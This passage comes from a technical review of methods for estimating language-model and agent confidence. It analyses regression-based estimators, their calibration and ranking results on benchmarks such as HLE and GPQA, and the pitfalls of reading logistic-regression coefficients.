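|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write a search query | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 2. Choose a source | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3. Give the answer | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

One feature from each family works out as follows, with n_t for the number of tokens in step t:

- Dynamics, the lowest change in mean confidence between steps: min(x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₂) = min(−0.30, 0.35) = −0.30
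- Position, the mean confidence of the last step: x₃ = 0.95
- Stability, the average spread: (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃) / 3 = 0.21
- Structure, the average number of tokens per step: (n₁ + n₂ + n₃) / 3 = 3.3

A last-step score would use only the 0.95. The drop of 0.30 and the high average spread reflect the doubtful choice of source, and the regression learns from the labels how much weight to give each.

Some of the features are harder to interpret than their names suggest. Five of them use "attention entropy", which is unrelated to the attention mechanism in language models. It is the entropy of the shares obtained by dividing each token's confidence by the total for the step. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low value as a sign of focus. However, when the token confidences are similar, the shares are nearly equal and the entropy is close to the logarithm of the number of tokens. In the example, the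 confident final step has an entropy of 1.38, just below ln 4, while the less confident second step has an entropy of only 0.56, mainly because it is shorter. The feature may therefore measure length more than focus. Four pairs of features also have identical formulas, so there are at most 44 distinct features.

The method has two versions. The full version keeps all 48 features and uses an L2 penalty. The reduced version uses an L1 penalty, which left about 5 to 23 features on average, depending on the benchmark. In both versions, computing the features takes less than 10 milliseconds for a run of 2,000 tokens, and the language model doesn't have to generate anything extra.

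### Tests on eight benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues used three sets of factual questions (SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA), four sets of reasoning problems (MATH500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and HLE) and GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that often require several tools. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, used here without their multiple-choice options. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) has questions that are difficult even for experts. They used 448 questions from GPQA, 165 from GAIA and 500 from each of the other benchmarks.

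The agents wrote Python code to call tools such as web search. The six language models, all from 2024 and 2025, were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the correctness labels by comparing each final answer with the reference.

The scores come from five-fold cross-validation, but Zhang and colleagues apparently used the same folds to choose the penalty strength from 15 candidates by average score. This makes the results too favourable. The effect is probably small because they chose only one setting this way, but some of the differences between methods are small too.

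The table compares both versions with the model's stated confidence and with the average token probability in the last step, before and after temperature scaling. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

| Method | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121, 0.655 | 0.454, 0.593 | 0.656, 0.614 |
| Last-step probability | 0.101, 0.699 | 0.424, 0.614 | 0.686, 0.604 |
| Last-step probability, temperature-scaled | 0.071, 0.698 | 0.139, 0.610 | 0.436, 0.628 |
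| All 48 features (L2) | 0.075, 0.727 | 0.124, 0.704 | 0.072, 0.617 |
| Selected features (L1) | 0.068, 0.752 | 0.102, 0.706 | 0.031, 0.644 |

On SimpleQA, the reduced version is hardly better calibrated than the temperature-scaled last-step probability, but it ranks runs better. Ranking improves more on GPQA, where the AUROC rises from about 0.61 to 0.71. Zhang and colleagues also report gains for all six models on SimpleQA and for a more elaborate agent program on GPQA. Across the eight benchmarks, the reduced version's AUROC ranges from 0.64 on HLE to 0.82 on MATH500.

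Using more of the run doesn't by itself guarantee a better confidence estimate. A simple average of the token probabilities over all steps had an AUROC of 0.69 on SimpleQA, 0.65 on GPQA and 0.55 on HLE, and it beat the last step only on GPQA. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, found that the performance of such scores depends heavily on how the steps are combined. For Qwen3.5-9B on simulated telecom support, the probability of the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over all turns and 0.23 from the first turn alone. No rule for combining steps worked across all models and tasks. A regression can give a feature a negative weight where its relationship to success reverses, but it needs labelled runs to learn that weight.

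### Good calibration and weak ranking on HLE

On HLE, the method has the lowest ECE in the table (0.031) but a low AUROC (0.644). This can happen if most runs fail and the estimator gives nearly all of them a low confidence.

Zhang and colleagues don't report the success rate on HLE, but the last-step scores allow a rough estimate. If confidence is too high throughout and varies little between runs, ECE is the mean confidence minus the success rate a, and

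Brier ≈ ECE² + a(1 − a)

The last-step probability had a Brier score of 0.561 and an ECE of 0.686. Subtracting the squared ECE from the Brier score leaves about 0.09 for a(1 − a), where a is the success rate, which implies that about 10% of runs succeeded. An estimator that returned 0.10 for every run would then have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.09. The reduced version's Brier score is 0.090 and the full version's is 0.098, so neither appears to beat this constant forecast on Brier score.

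Temperature scaling did badly on HLE because it can't move a confidence from above one half to below it. If nearly all the original confidences are above one half and 10% of runs succeed, the ECE can't fall much below 0.40, and the reported value is 0.436. On GPQA, the same calculation gives a success rate of about 37% and a minimum ECE of about 0.13, close to the reported 0.139. Much of the method's calibration advantage on these two benchmarks may therefore come from its intercept, which could work just as well with a single feature.

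The study has no single-feature regression to test this. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) made the comparison on interactive coding tasks. The 48 features had a higher AUROC than the average token probability in all nine settings but a lower ECE in only four.

The ranking advantage on HLE is also uncertain. The reduced version's AUROC was 0.016 higher than the temperature-scaled last step's, which is less than its standard deviation of 0.020 between repetitions. Temperature scaling should not change the order of runs, yet it raised the last-step AUROC from 0.604 to 0.628. A difference of that size can evidently arise from how the evaluation splits or combines the data.

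The low success rate matters when interpreting the individual examples that Zhang and colleagues give. In one, an agent wrongly calculated the frequency of the last note of the German folk song "Hänschen klein". The method lowered the last-step confidence from 0.973 to 0.052, but a constant forecast of 0.10 would have done nearly as well.

### Label errors and missing token probabilities

Zhang and colleagues found that 90 to 95% of a sample of the AI judge's verdicts agreed with those of human experts. Even a small error rate matters when successes are rare. Suppose 50 of 500 runs succeed and the judge mislabels 5% of the successes and 5% of the failures. It would count 22 or 23 failures as successes, so about a third of the apparent successes would be false. Even an estimator that perfectly separated real successes from real failures would then have an AUROC of only about 0.84. They don't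 report the judge's accuracy for each benchmark, so the size of the effect on HLE is unknown.

A more basic limit is that the method needs token probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Zhang and colleagues note that it can't be applied to Anthropic's Claude models for this reason. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned token probabilities but Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't, which left GPT as the only one of the three families that still provided them. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), seven of the nine models tested didn't provide them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can still use the method.

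Stated confidence doesn't require token probabilities, and it may have become much more useful than the Salesforce results suggest. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, on web research tasks and HLE, asking the agent for a confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The final value's AUROC averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 on HLE, where about 34% of runs succeeded. Averages and other simple summaries of the earlier values did no better than the final one. A logistic regression on five uncertainty signals didn't beat stated confidence either, though Li and colleagues didn't test the 48 features. For newer models, an estimator built from the whole run should therefore have to beat the final stated confidence to justify collecting labels.

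Zhang and colleagues also suggest applying their features to unfinished runs, so that a system could stop or correct an agent before it fails. But halfway through a run, none of the signals that Li and colleagues tested had an average AUROC above 0.60, and combining the signals didn't help. They attribute this partly to agents changing direction, which happened in 87% of the runs on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches. Low confidence in a search that the agent later abandons is weak evidence of whether its final answer will be right.

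## What a coefficient says about confidence

Pedapati et al. and Zhang et al. chose logistic regression partly because people can interpret its coefficients, and both groups used them to draw conclusions about how language models fail. Judging those conclusions requires knowing what a coefficient measures.

### From log-odds to probability

Raising a feature by one unit while holding the others fixed adds the feature's coefficient w to the log-odds. It therefore multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by e^w, the odds ratio.

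*Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026), for example, uses a regression to predict which numerical questions about personal finance a language model will answer correctly. The coefficient for the number of reasoning steps is 0.332, which gives an odds ratio of 1.39, so each additional step is associated with 39% higher odds of a correct answer. The coefficient for questions that require a comparison is −1.334, which gives an odds ratio of 0.26, or 74% lower odds. These percentages are changes in odds, not in probability. The table applies both odds ratios to three starting probabilities.

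| Starting probability | With one more step | With a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

A comparison lowers the probability by 29 percentage points from 0.50 but by only 7 from 0.10. For small changes in a feature, the change in probability is approximately

Δp ≈ w · p(1 − p) · Δx

Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, a one-unit increase in a feature changes the probability by at most a quarter of its coefficient. A coefficient of 0.332 can add at most about 8 percentage points.

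An odds ratio compares odds, but researchers sometimes treat it as a ratio of probabilities. *Dementia Through Different Eyes* (2025) uses a regression to predict when a language model will assign the label "Dementia". The coefficient for disfluencies is 2.16, and the paper interprets the odds ratio of 8.67 to mean that the model is about 9 times more likely to choose "Dementia" than "Healthy". It actually means that disfluencies multiply the odds of "Dementia" by 8.67. If the model would otherwise choose "Dementia" half the time, disfluencies raise the probability to 0.90, which is 1.8 times as high. The two ratios are close only when the outcome is rare, such as when its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.08. Correct answers are usually common, so this mistake would badly exaggerate a feature's effect on confidence.

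The average marginal effect gives a single figure in probability units. It is the change in predicted probability, averaged over all cases. *Cultural proximity reveals a local premium in collective memory* reports it alongside its logistic coefficients. If a third of the questions started at each probability in the table, an additional step would add just under 5 points on average. A different mix of questions would give a different average, even with the same coefficient.

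*Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) fits a simpler model, an ordinary linear regression, to the correctness labels, so each coefficient can be read directly as a change in probability. This is convenient for describing a dataset but less suitable for a confidence estimator, because the predicted confidences can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

A coefficient's meaning also depends on the other features, which are assumed to stay the same. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) compares regressions on one feature at a time with a regression on all the features. The trends were similar, but the coefficients were usually smaller in the joint regression, where each one reflects only what its feature adds to the others and not the information they share. Some features can't vary separately. If repeated answers are identical word for word,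 the number of distinct meanings has to be 1. The duplicate features in the Salesforce method, such as the "spread" and "volatility" of the first step, always change together.

### Units and standardisation

Suppose an estimator has a weight of 1.5 on overlap in wording and −0.5 on the number of distinct meanings. The first weight is three times as large in magnitude, but the two can't be compared directly because the features have different units. One unit of overlap is the whole distance from no shared words to identical answers, while one unit of the count is a single additional meaning. Real answers rarely differ by a full unit of overlap, but they often differ by one or two meanings.

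A fairer comparison multiplies each weight by the standard deviation of its feature, which is a typical distance from the mean. If the standard deviations are 0.25 for overlap and 1.2 for the count, the results are:

- Overlap in wording: 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375
- Number of distinct meanings: −0.5 × 1.2 = −0.6

The number of meanings therefore has the larger typical effect on the log-odds, although its raw weight is smaller. These products are standardised coefficients. Researchers can also get them directly by standardising the features before fitting. If the model is fitted with a penalty, however, the results can differ, because the penalty acts differently on the rescaled features.

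Standardised coefficients depend on the answers used to compute them. Suppose a more consistent language model reduced the standard deviation of the count to 0.4. The count's standardised coefficient would then be −0.2, and overlap would rank first if its own standard deviation stayed at 0.25, even though the estimator's formula was the same. So a feature may rank high for one language model and low for another simply because it varies more in the first model's answers.

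### Explaining a single confidence

A coefficient describes the estimator as a whole, so explaining why one particular answer got a low confidence requires a different calculation. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) describes the coefficient w as a global attribution and the product w · x as a local one, for a single case. But this product is hard to interpret for many confidence features. For example, the number of meanings is never below 1, so with a negative weight it would seem to lower the confidence even when all the answers agree.

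Measuring each feature from its mean avoids this problem:

contribution = w · (x − mean of x)

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves that this contribution is the feature's Shapley value if the model is linear and the features are independent. A feature's Shapley value is its share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) made Shapley values a common tool in machine learning under the name SHAP. In logistic regression, the formula applies to the log-odds. The contributions add up to the difference between the prediction's log-odds and the average log-odds, even if the features are correlated.

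The table shows the formula's results for the estimator with weights of 1.5 and −0.5, assuming an intercept of 0.9 and mean values of 0.6 for overlap and 2 for the number of meanings.

| | Overlap | Meanings | Contribution of overlap | Contribution of meanings | Log-odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average values | 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Answer A | 0.2 | 2 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
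| Answer B | 0.5 | 5 | −0.15 | −1.50 | −0.85 | 0.30 |

The number of meanings is the more important feature overall, but it contributes nothing to the low confidence in answer A. The product w · x would have given contributions of 0.3 for overlap and −1.0 for meanings, wrongly attributing the low confidence to the number of meanings. The mean isn't a perfect reference point either. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that the mean of a discrete feature often has no natural interpretation, and an average of 2.4 meanings is an example.

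The contributions also can't show how features interact. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) explains that the contribution of one feature in a linear model doesn't depend on the value of any other. An overlap of 0.2 lowers the log-odds by 0.6 whether the answers have one meaning or five. Low overlap may be harmless when all the answers mean the same thing, but this estimator could learn that only with an additional feature that combines overlap and the number of meanings.

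*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* gives two real cases. GPT-4o-mini judged whether one sentence follows from another, and a regression combined its answers to ten narrower questions about each pair. The regression predicts the right label rather than whether an answer is correct, but the arithmetic is the same. In both cases, the model's stated confidence implied a probability of 0.85 that the sentence didn't follow. The regression correctly lowered this to 0.09 in one case and wrongly lowered it to 0.13 in the other.

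The largest coefficient listed, −2.71, belongs to a question about entailment, but it explains none of the difference between the two cases because the model's score on that question was 0.90 in both. Overlap in wording, with a coefficient of −2.60 and values of 0.75 and 0.50, accounts for a difference of 0.65 in log-odds. The coefficients account exactly for each probability, but nothing in them indicates that one of the probabilities is a mistake. They also depend on the training sample. When the researchers repeated the fit on ten different splits of the data, only five to seven of the ten coefficients had a stable sign.

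### The IBM rankings

Pedapati and colleagues rank up to four features for each combination of language model and dataset by the absolute value of their coefficients, omitting any below 0.0001. The table shows which feature ranked first.

| Dataset | Feature with the largest coefficient |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA, CoQA | Overlap under repeated sampling, for all four models |
| SQuAD | Overlap under sentence reordering, for all four models |
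| Natural Questions | Overlap under paraphrasing for Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-4; number of meanings under stopword removal for Flan-UL2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, XSum | Overlap under repeated sampling for Pegasus; overlap under stopword removal for BART |

The number of meanings under entity repetition came second for three of the four models on both SQuAD and CoQA.

Pedapati and colleagues conclude that variation between answers to the same prompt is a strong sign of whether an answer is correct. They infer the same about order bias and brittleness to redundant information, because reordering and repetition rank high on SQuAD and the summaries. They noticed that different models share leading features on the same dataset, so they tried one model's regression on another model's answers.

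The rankings include neither the signs nor the sizes of the coefficients, so a reader can't check whether overlap has a positive weight and the number of meanings a negative one, as one would expect, or whether the first feature is far ahead of the second. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) includes both in its table for an L1-penalised regression that predicts whether a chain of reasoning leads to the correct answer. The share of exploration in the reasoning has a coefficient of −0.54, while moving from exploration to monitoring has one of +0.41. Exploration therefore went with failure overall, but moving from exploration to monitoring went with success, a difference that a ranking without signs would hide.

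It is also unclear whether the IBM features were in comparable units, since Pedapati and colleagues don't mention standardising them. Overlap runs from 0 to 1 and the number of meanings from 1 to 5, so raw weights would tend to be larger for overlap. Overlap features come first in 19 of the 20 rankings, which may reflect a real advantage or just the units. Comparing overlap features with each other is safer, because they share a scale and probably vary by similar amounts.

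The lead of sentence reordering on SQuAD is therefore one of the more credible results, but it isn't evidence of order bias by itself. The weight reflects an association between correctness and agreement among answers across reordered passages. Order bias means that changing the order changes the answer. Demonstrating it would require comparing how much the answers vary with and without reordering, since random sampling can produce variation in both cases. The inference about redundant information needs the same comparison.

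The results for Flan-UL2 on SQuAD are better evidence that reordering is useful. There, overlap under reordering is the only feature with a coefficient above 0.0001, so the regression's AUROC of 0.80 must come almost entirely from that feature. Overlap under ordinary sampling had an AUROC of 0.70 in the same study. Reordering therefore seems to have made overlap a better predictor in this case.

Feature names can also mislead. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, reordering is mostly another round of ordinary sampling. It appears in Pedapati and colleagues' ranking for Mistral on TriviaQA and for all four models on Natural Questions, although they say that reordering and repetition are absent on both datasets because neither has passages. They give the same reason for paraphrasing and stopword removal mattering more there.

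A feature missing from the model may still be informative. An L1 penalty may drop it because another feature carries the same information, or researchers may remove it in a separate step. In *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026), an L1-penalised estimator sometimes ended up with a single feature because the procedure replaced the fitted regression with one feature whenever that feature did better on the validation data, not because the penalty had removed the others.

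### The Salesforce rankings

Zhang and colleagues fitted their L1-penalised regression five times on each of eight benchmarks and recorded which features had the largest absolute weights. No feature ranked first in more than 5 of the 40 fits. The ten most frequent top features account for 35 of the fits. The table divides those 35 first places by feature family and compares each family's count with the number expected if all 48 features were equally likely to rank first.

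| Family | Features | First places among the ten listed features | Expected by chance in 40 fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 14 | 15 | 12 |
| Stability | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Structure | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Dynamics | 19 | 4 | 16 |

In the main text, Zhang and colleagues rank positional features as the strongest signals of failure, followed by stability and dynamics. In the appendix, they call dynamics and stability the most dominant indicators and describe position and structure as complementary. The two accounts partly reflect different ways of counting. Positional features rank first most often, while dynamics features most often receive a non-zero weight. But dynamics is the largest family, with 40% of all the features, so it would probably lead the second count even if the penalty selected features at random.

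The counts in the appendix favor stability, not dynamics, as the dominant feature family. Among the ten features most often in the top five, stability features appeared 41 times, compared with 34 for position, 19 for structure and 7 for dynamics.

The main text attributes the top rank of position features to "a flawed start or a shaky conclusion". The evidence is mostly about the conclusion, because features of the last step take 12 of the 15 first places and features of the first step take only 3. Even for the last step, the published weights don't show that shakiness predicts failure, because they are absolute values. A large weight on confidence in the last step could mean that confident endings are associated with either success or failure.

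Step length may be an important part of the explanation. Two features based on token counts came first in 7 fits, and two based on "attention entropy", which tends to rise with the number of tokens, came first in another 8. Together, these four features came first as often as the whole positional family, which overlaps with them. Long steps may accompany difficult tasks or indicate that an agent is working carefully. The signs of the coefficients would help to distinguish these possibilities.

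Zhang and colleagues don't mention standardising their features either, but their results suggest that they did. The variation in tokens per step, which tied for the most first-place rankings, can easily differ by dozens of tokens between runs, while some other features vary by only a few tenths. If it also had a larger raw weight than those features, it would almost entirely determine the confidence, which would nearly always be close to 0 or 1. The rankings are therefore probably comparable across features with different units, unlike those of the IBM study.

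They also interpret the differences between benchmarks. On SimpleQA, the important weights are spread over dynamics, stability and position, which they take to mean that a run can fail at several stages. They suggest that on GPQA, where the weights are concentrated in position, a hesitant ending is an especially strong sign of failure after a long chain of reasoning. The weights show which features helped predict success on each benchmark, but these explanations of failure are hypotheses, and testing them would require examining the failed runs.

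### Coefficients as an account of how errors form

*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) reports signed coefficients, which makes their interpretation easier to check. Each layer of a language model adds a vector to a running internal state, and the paper's features describe the size and direction of these updates as the model answers a multiple-choice question. The regression predicts the probability of an error, so a positive coefficient here means that confidence falls as the feature increases.

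The regression also includes the product of each feature and p, the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer. If a feature has weight w and its product with p has weight v, the feature's effective coefficient is w + v · p. The same unusual update can therefore shift the log-odds more when the model is confident than when it is unsure, which a regression without these products can't represent.

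Eusebi and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-14B's errors on HaluSum, a set of questions about summaries, as cases where the model settles on an answer too early and then makes a late correction that breaks with the running state. The coefficients support the description of a late correction, since in the last quarter of the layers, large updates have positive weights and updates that agree with the running state have negative ones.

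The evidence for premature commitment is weaker. The only middle-layer coefficient they cite, for alignment with the final state, is negative, meaning that earlier alignment went with fewer errors. Early commitment does appear in their comparison of two answers from another dataset, MMLU. The model gave both answers a probability of about 0.97, and the wrong one had aligned with its final direction much earlier. But a single pair can't establish how errors usually form on HaluSum.

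Eusebi and colleagues also explained individual predictions by comparing answers in pairs rather than comparing each answer with the mean. They paired wrong answers from Llama 3.2 3B with correct ones to which the model had given nearly the same probability. For each pair, they multiplied the difference in each feature by that feature's effective coefficient. The size of late updates contributed most on both HaluSum and a set of dialogue questions. This method isolates what the regression adds to the model's own probability. However, they averaged over only the 100 pairs that the regression had separated most clearly, so the result explains the regression's clearest successes and leaves out the errors it missed.

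## When coefficients mislead

Treating a heavily weighted feature as the reason an answer can be trusted assumes that the weight reflects the feature itself and not its relation to the other inputs, that the regression omits nothing important, and that the labels accurately mark correct answers. If any of these assumptions fails, the weight can mislead even when the estimator predicts well.

### Correlated features

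Confidence features often measure similar things. For example, answers that agree under one edit to the prompt usually agree under another. The regression divides the weight for this shared information among the features, and the resulting coefficients can look strange.

The effect is easiest to see in ordinary linear regression with two standardised features, for which Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, give the exact weights. If r₁ and r₂ are the features' correlations with correctness and ρ is their correlation with each other,

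w₁ = (r₁ − ρ·r₂) / (1 − ρ²)

w₂ = (r₂ − ρ·r₁) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose overlap in wording correlates with correctness at 0.40 under ordinary sampling and 0.30 under paraphrasing, and the two overlap features correlate with each other at 0.9. The weights are then 0.68 and −0.32. Overlap under paraphrasing gets a negative weight even though it correlates positively with correctness. *Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* calls this negative suppression. The weight only means that, among answers with the same overlap under ordinary sampling, those with more overlap under paraphrasing were less often correct.

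The negative weight improves the predictions slightly, raising the correlation with correctness from 0.40 for the first feature alone to 0.42 for the combined score. Dropping the second feature would hardly change the predictions, but it would cut the first feature's weight from 0.68 to 0.40. If the second feature's correlation with correctness were 0.38 instead of 0.30, the weights would be 0.31 and 0.11, and both features would appear to indicate correctness. Logistic weights are on a different scale but behave similarly.

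A feature can get a weight even if it is unrelated to correctness. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes such features, called suppressors, with a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure varies with age, a model can use age to adjust the blood pressure reading, so age gets a weight. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, drew attention to the problem in brain imaging, where researchers were using weights to locate brain activity.

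Answer length can be a suppressor in a confidence estimator. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so longer answers tend to have lower values. If each token lowers the sum by 0.2 on average, and correct and wrong answers have the same average length, the regression should add 0.2 back for each token. With a weight of 1.5 on the log-probability, the number of tokens would get a weight of 0.3. This positive weight only corrects the log-probability for length, though a reader could mistake it for evidence that the language model is more reliable when it writes longer answers.

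Haufe and colleagues also proposed reporting the covariance between each feature and the model's output instead of the feature's weight. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies this method to brain scans. In the two-feature example, the covariances are 0.40 and 0.30, which correctly shows that both features are good signs. In the length example, the covariance between length and the log-odds is zero. Covariances show which features accompany high confidence, but not how the estimator combines them.

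An L1 penalty makes the division of credit even more arbitrary. If two features are identical, the weight pairs (0.6, 0), (0.3, 0.3) and (0, 0.6) give the same predictions and the same penalty. An L2 penalty favours the even split because it sums the squared weights. If the features are only nearly identical, L1 tends to keep whichever does slightly better in the training sample.

This affects the Salesforce rankings. Zhang and colleagues rank the average "attention spread" and the average "token volatility" separately, although the two are duplicates. In 40 fits, the first had one of the five largest weights 10 times and the second 7 times. If those appearances all came from different fits, this one quantity made the top five 17 times, more than any feature on the list.

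Another feature is the change in confidence, which is last-step confidence minus first-step confidence. Both of those are also features, so a weight of 1 on the change gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the last step and −1 on the first. Zhang and colleagues classify the change as a dynamics feature and the other two as positional. Dynamics features rank first four times in their list, and each time the feature is this change, so the regression could have made the same predictions using positional features instead.

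### Variables outside the regression

The formula shows that adding a correlated feature changes the other weights. In logistic regression, the weights can change even when the added feature is unrelated to the other features. Mood (2010) pointed this out to sociologists in *Logistic Regression*.

The table shows why, using an imaginary language model that gets half its questions from an easy set and half from a hard one. Agreement between the model's repeated answers is either low or high, and it is high equally often in both sets.

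| Questions | Correct with low agreement | Correct with high agreement | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 12% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Easy | 88% | 98% | 2.0 |
| Both together | 50% | 74% | 1.05 |

A regression that includes difficulty gives agreement a weight of 2. Leaving difficulty out lowers the weight to 1.05, even though difficulty and agreement are unrelated. The weights differ because log-odds don't average the way probabilities do. In probability terms, high agreement adds 38 percentage points on hard questions and 10 on easy ones, which averages to 24 points, the same as in the bottom row.

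Buis (2015), in *Logistic regression*, replied to Mood that the usual interpretations are often legitimate. In a confidence estimator, 1.05 is the correct weight if the estimator has no information about difficulty, because confidence is the probability of a correct answer given the available features. Comparing weights between language models is riskier. If agreement has a weight of 2 for one model and 1.05 for another, it may be equally informative for both, and the second weight may be smaller because that model's test questions vary more in difficulty.

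Agreement is probably also related to real differences in difficulty between questions. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, sampled ten answers per question from small Qwen2.5 models and predicted whether the answers would vary more than usual. A simple classifier that used only the words of the question had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.89 across 11 combinations of model and factual question set. In nine of the 11, a probe on the model's earliest informative layer did no better. So agreement partly reflects the kind of question, and some of its weight in the regression may come from identifying topics the model knows well. Adding features of the question to the regression would help separate the effect of topic from that of agreement.

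Even if a regression omits nothing important, its coefficients don't all have the same causal meaning. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, criticise interpreting every coefficient as an effect. The name refers to the table where medical papers usually report such a regression. A regression that correctly estimates the effect of X on Y by adjusting for Z doesn't necessarily estimate the effect of Z on Y (DAGitty, *The Table 2 Fallacy*).

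Giving a language model a relevant passage may make its answers both more accurate and more consistent. If a logistic model predicts correctness from agreement between answers and the presence of a passage, the passage's weight reflects only the benefit that doesn't show up as greater agreement. This weight could be close to zero even if removing the passages would make the answers much worse. Similarly, a large weight on agreement wouldn't mean that forcing the answers to agree would make them correct. *Reflection on modern methods* notes that estimating the effect of a different variable generally requires a different model, with its own choice of what to adjust for.

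### When the labels shape the weights

The usual form of ROUGE combines precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is the single word "Paris", a correct answer of n words that includes it has a precision of 1/n, a recall of 1 and a combined score of

2 / (n + 1)

The answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29. The longer answer would count as wrong under Pedapati and colleagues' threshold of 0.3, although their question-answering prompts discouraged such long answers.

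Labelling errors of this kind can produce a large weight. A language model might be right 80% of the time on both short and long answers, while the labelling procedure marks a quarter of its correct long answers as wrong. Its measured accuracy would then be 80% on short answers and 60% on long ones. A regression on these labels would give long answers a weight of −0.98, although they are as accurate as short ones. With accurate labels, length might have a positive weight, as in the log-probability example.

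Santilli and colleagues found a similar interaction when they tested eight uncertainty methods on four datasets and four language models. One method used the probability of the whole answer, which falls as tokens are added. Changing how answers were labelled as correct or incorrect changed how this method ranked against others, including probes trained on correctness labels.

Adjusting ROUGE doesn't fully solve the problem. Santilli and colleagues found that a badly chosen threshold could give nearly every answer the same label. ROUGE recall doesn't penalise extra words, but it matched human judgments less closely than the AI judges did, and a model can exploit it by listing several possible answers. AI judges may also be biased. Santilli and colleagues suggest that writing style could affect both a judge's verdict and a model's stated confidence, and that using the same language model for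 both could correlate the errors in the verdicts and the confidence scores.

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared three kinds of training labels for probes on Qwen3-8B. Labels from an AI judge gave higher AUROCs than labels from ROUGE or from AlignScore, a model trained to compare texts. This is some evidence in favour of AI judges. But a high AUROC doesn't prove that labels are accurate, because a bias shared by the features and the labels can also raise it.

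The IBM estimator used ROUGE for both its labels and its overlap features, so those features may rank high partly because of the scoring rule. Refitting the regression to the same answers with labels from an AI judge would show which weights depend on the ROUGE labels.

### What stated confidence predicts

Even a feature called "confidence" may predict something else better than it predicts correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested whether stated confidence better predicts correctness or a model's willingness to stand by its answer. Each language model answered a question and rated its confidence. In a separate step, it saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

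The main experiment used GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B without reasoning, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Stated confidence on a verbal scale predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65. The probability the model assigned to its chosen option did better, at 0.62 to 0.80.

Kumaran then used linear regression to remove from stated confidence the part that token probability could predict, and tested the remainder. Reversing the procedure showed what token probability adds to stated confidence. The table gives the median AUROC over the eight combinations of model and question set.

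| Signal | Correctness | Decision to withhold the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, after removing what token probability predicts | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability, after removing what stated confidence predicts | 0.69 | 0.63 |

Once token probability was accounted for, stated confidence had almost no relation to correctness, but it still predicted whether the model would withhold its answer. Similarly, in joint regressions, stated confidence on its own contributed a median of about 2% of the explained variation in correctness, while token probability contributed 42 to 87%.

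With r₁ for token probability and r₂ for stated confidence, the remainder's correlation with correctness has the same sign as r₂ − ρ·r₁, the numerator of w₂ in the formula for correlated features. If the remainder's AUROC is near 0.5, stated confidence would therefore get a weight near zero in a linear regression that also includes token probability.

The AUROC of the remainder was sometimes well below 0.5, with a minimum of 0.40. Kumaran considers this strong evidence that stated confidence isn't just a noisy estimate of correctness. But the numerical example with overlap under paraphrasing shows that a good indicator of correctness can have a remainder that is negatively related to correctness. This could also happen if stated confidence and token probability shared some errors, such as overconfidence on familiar topics.

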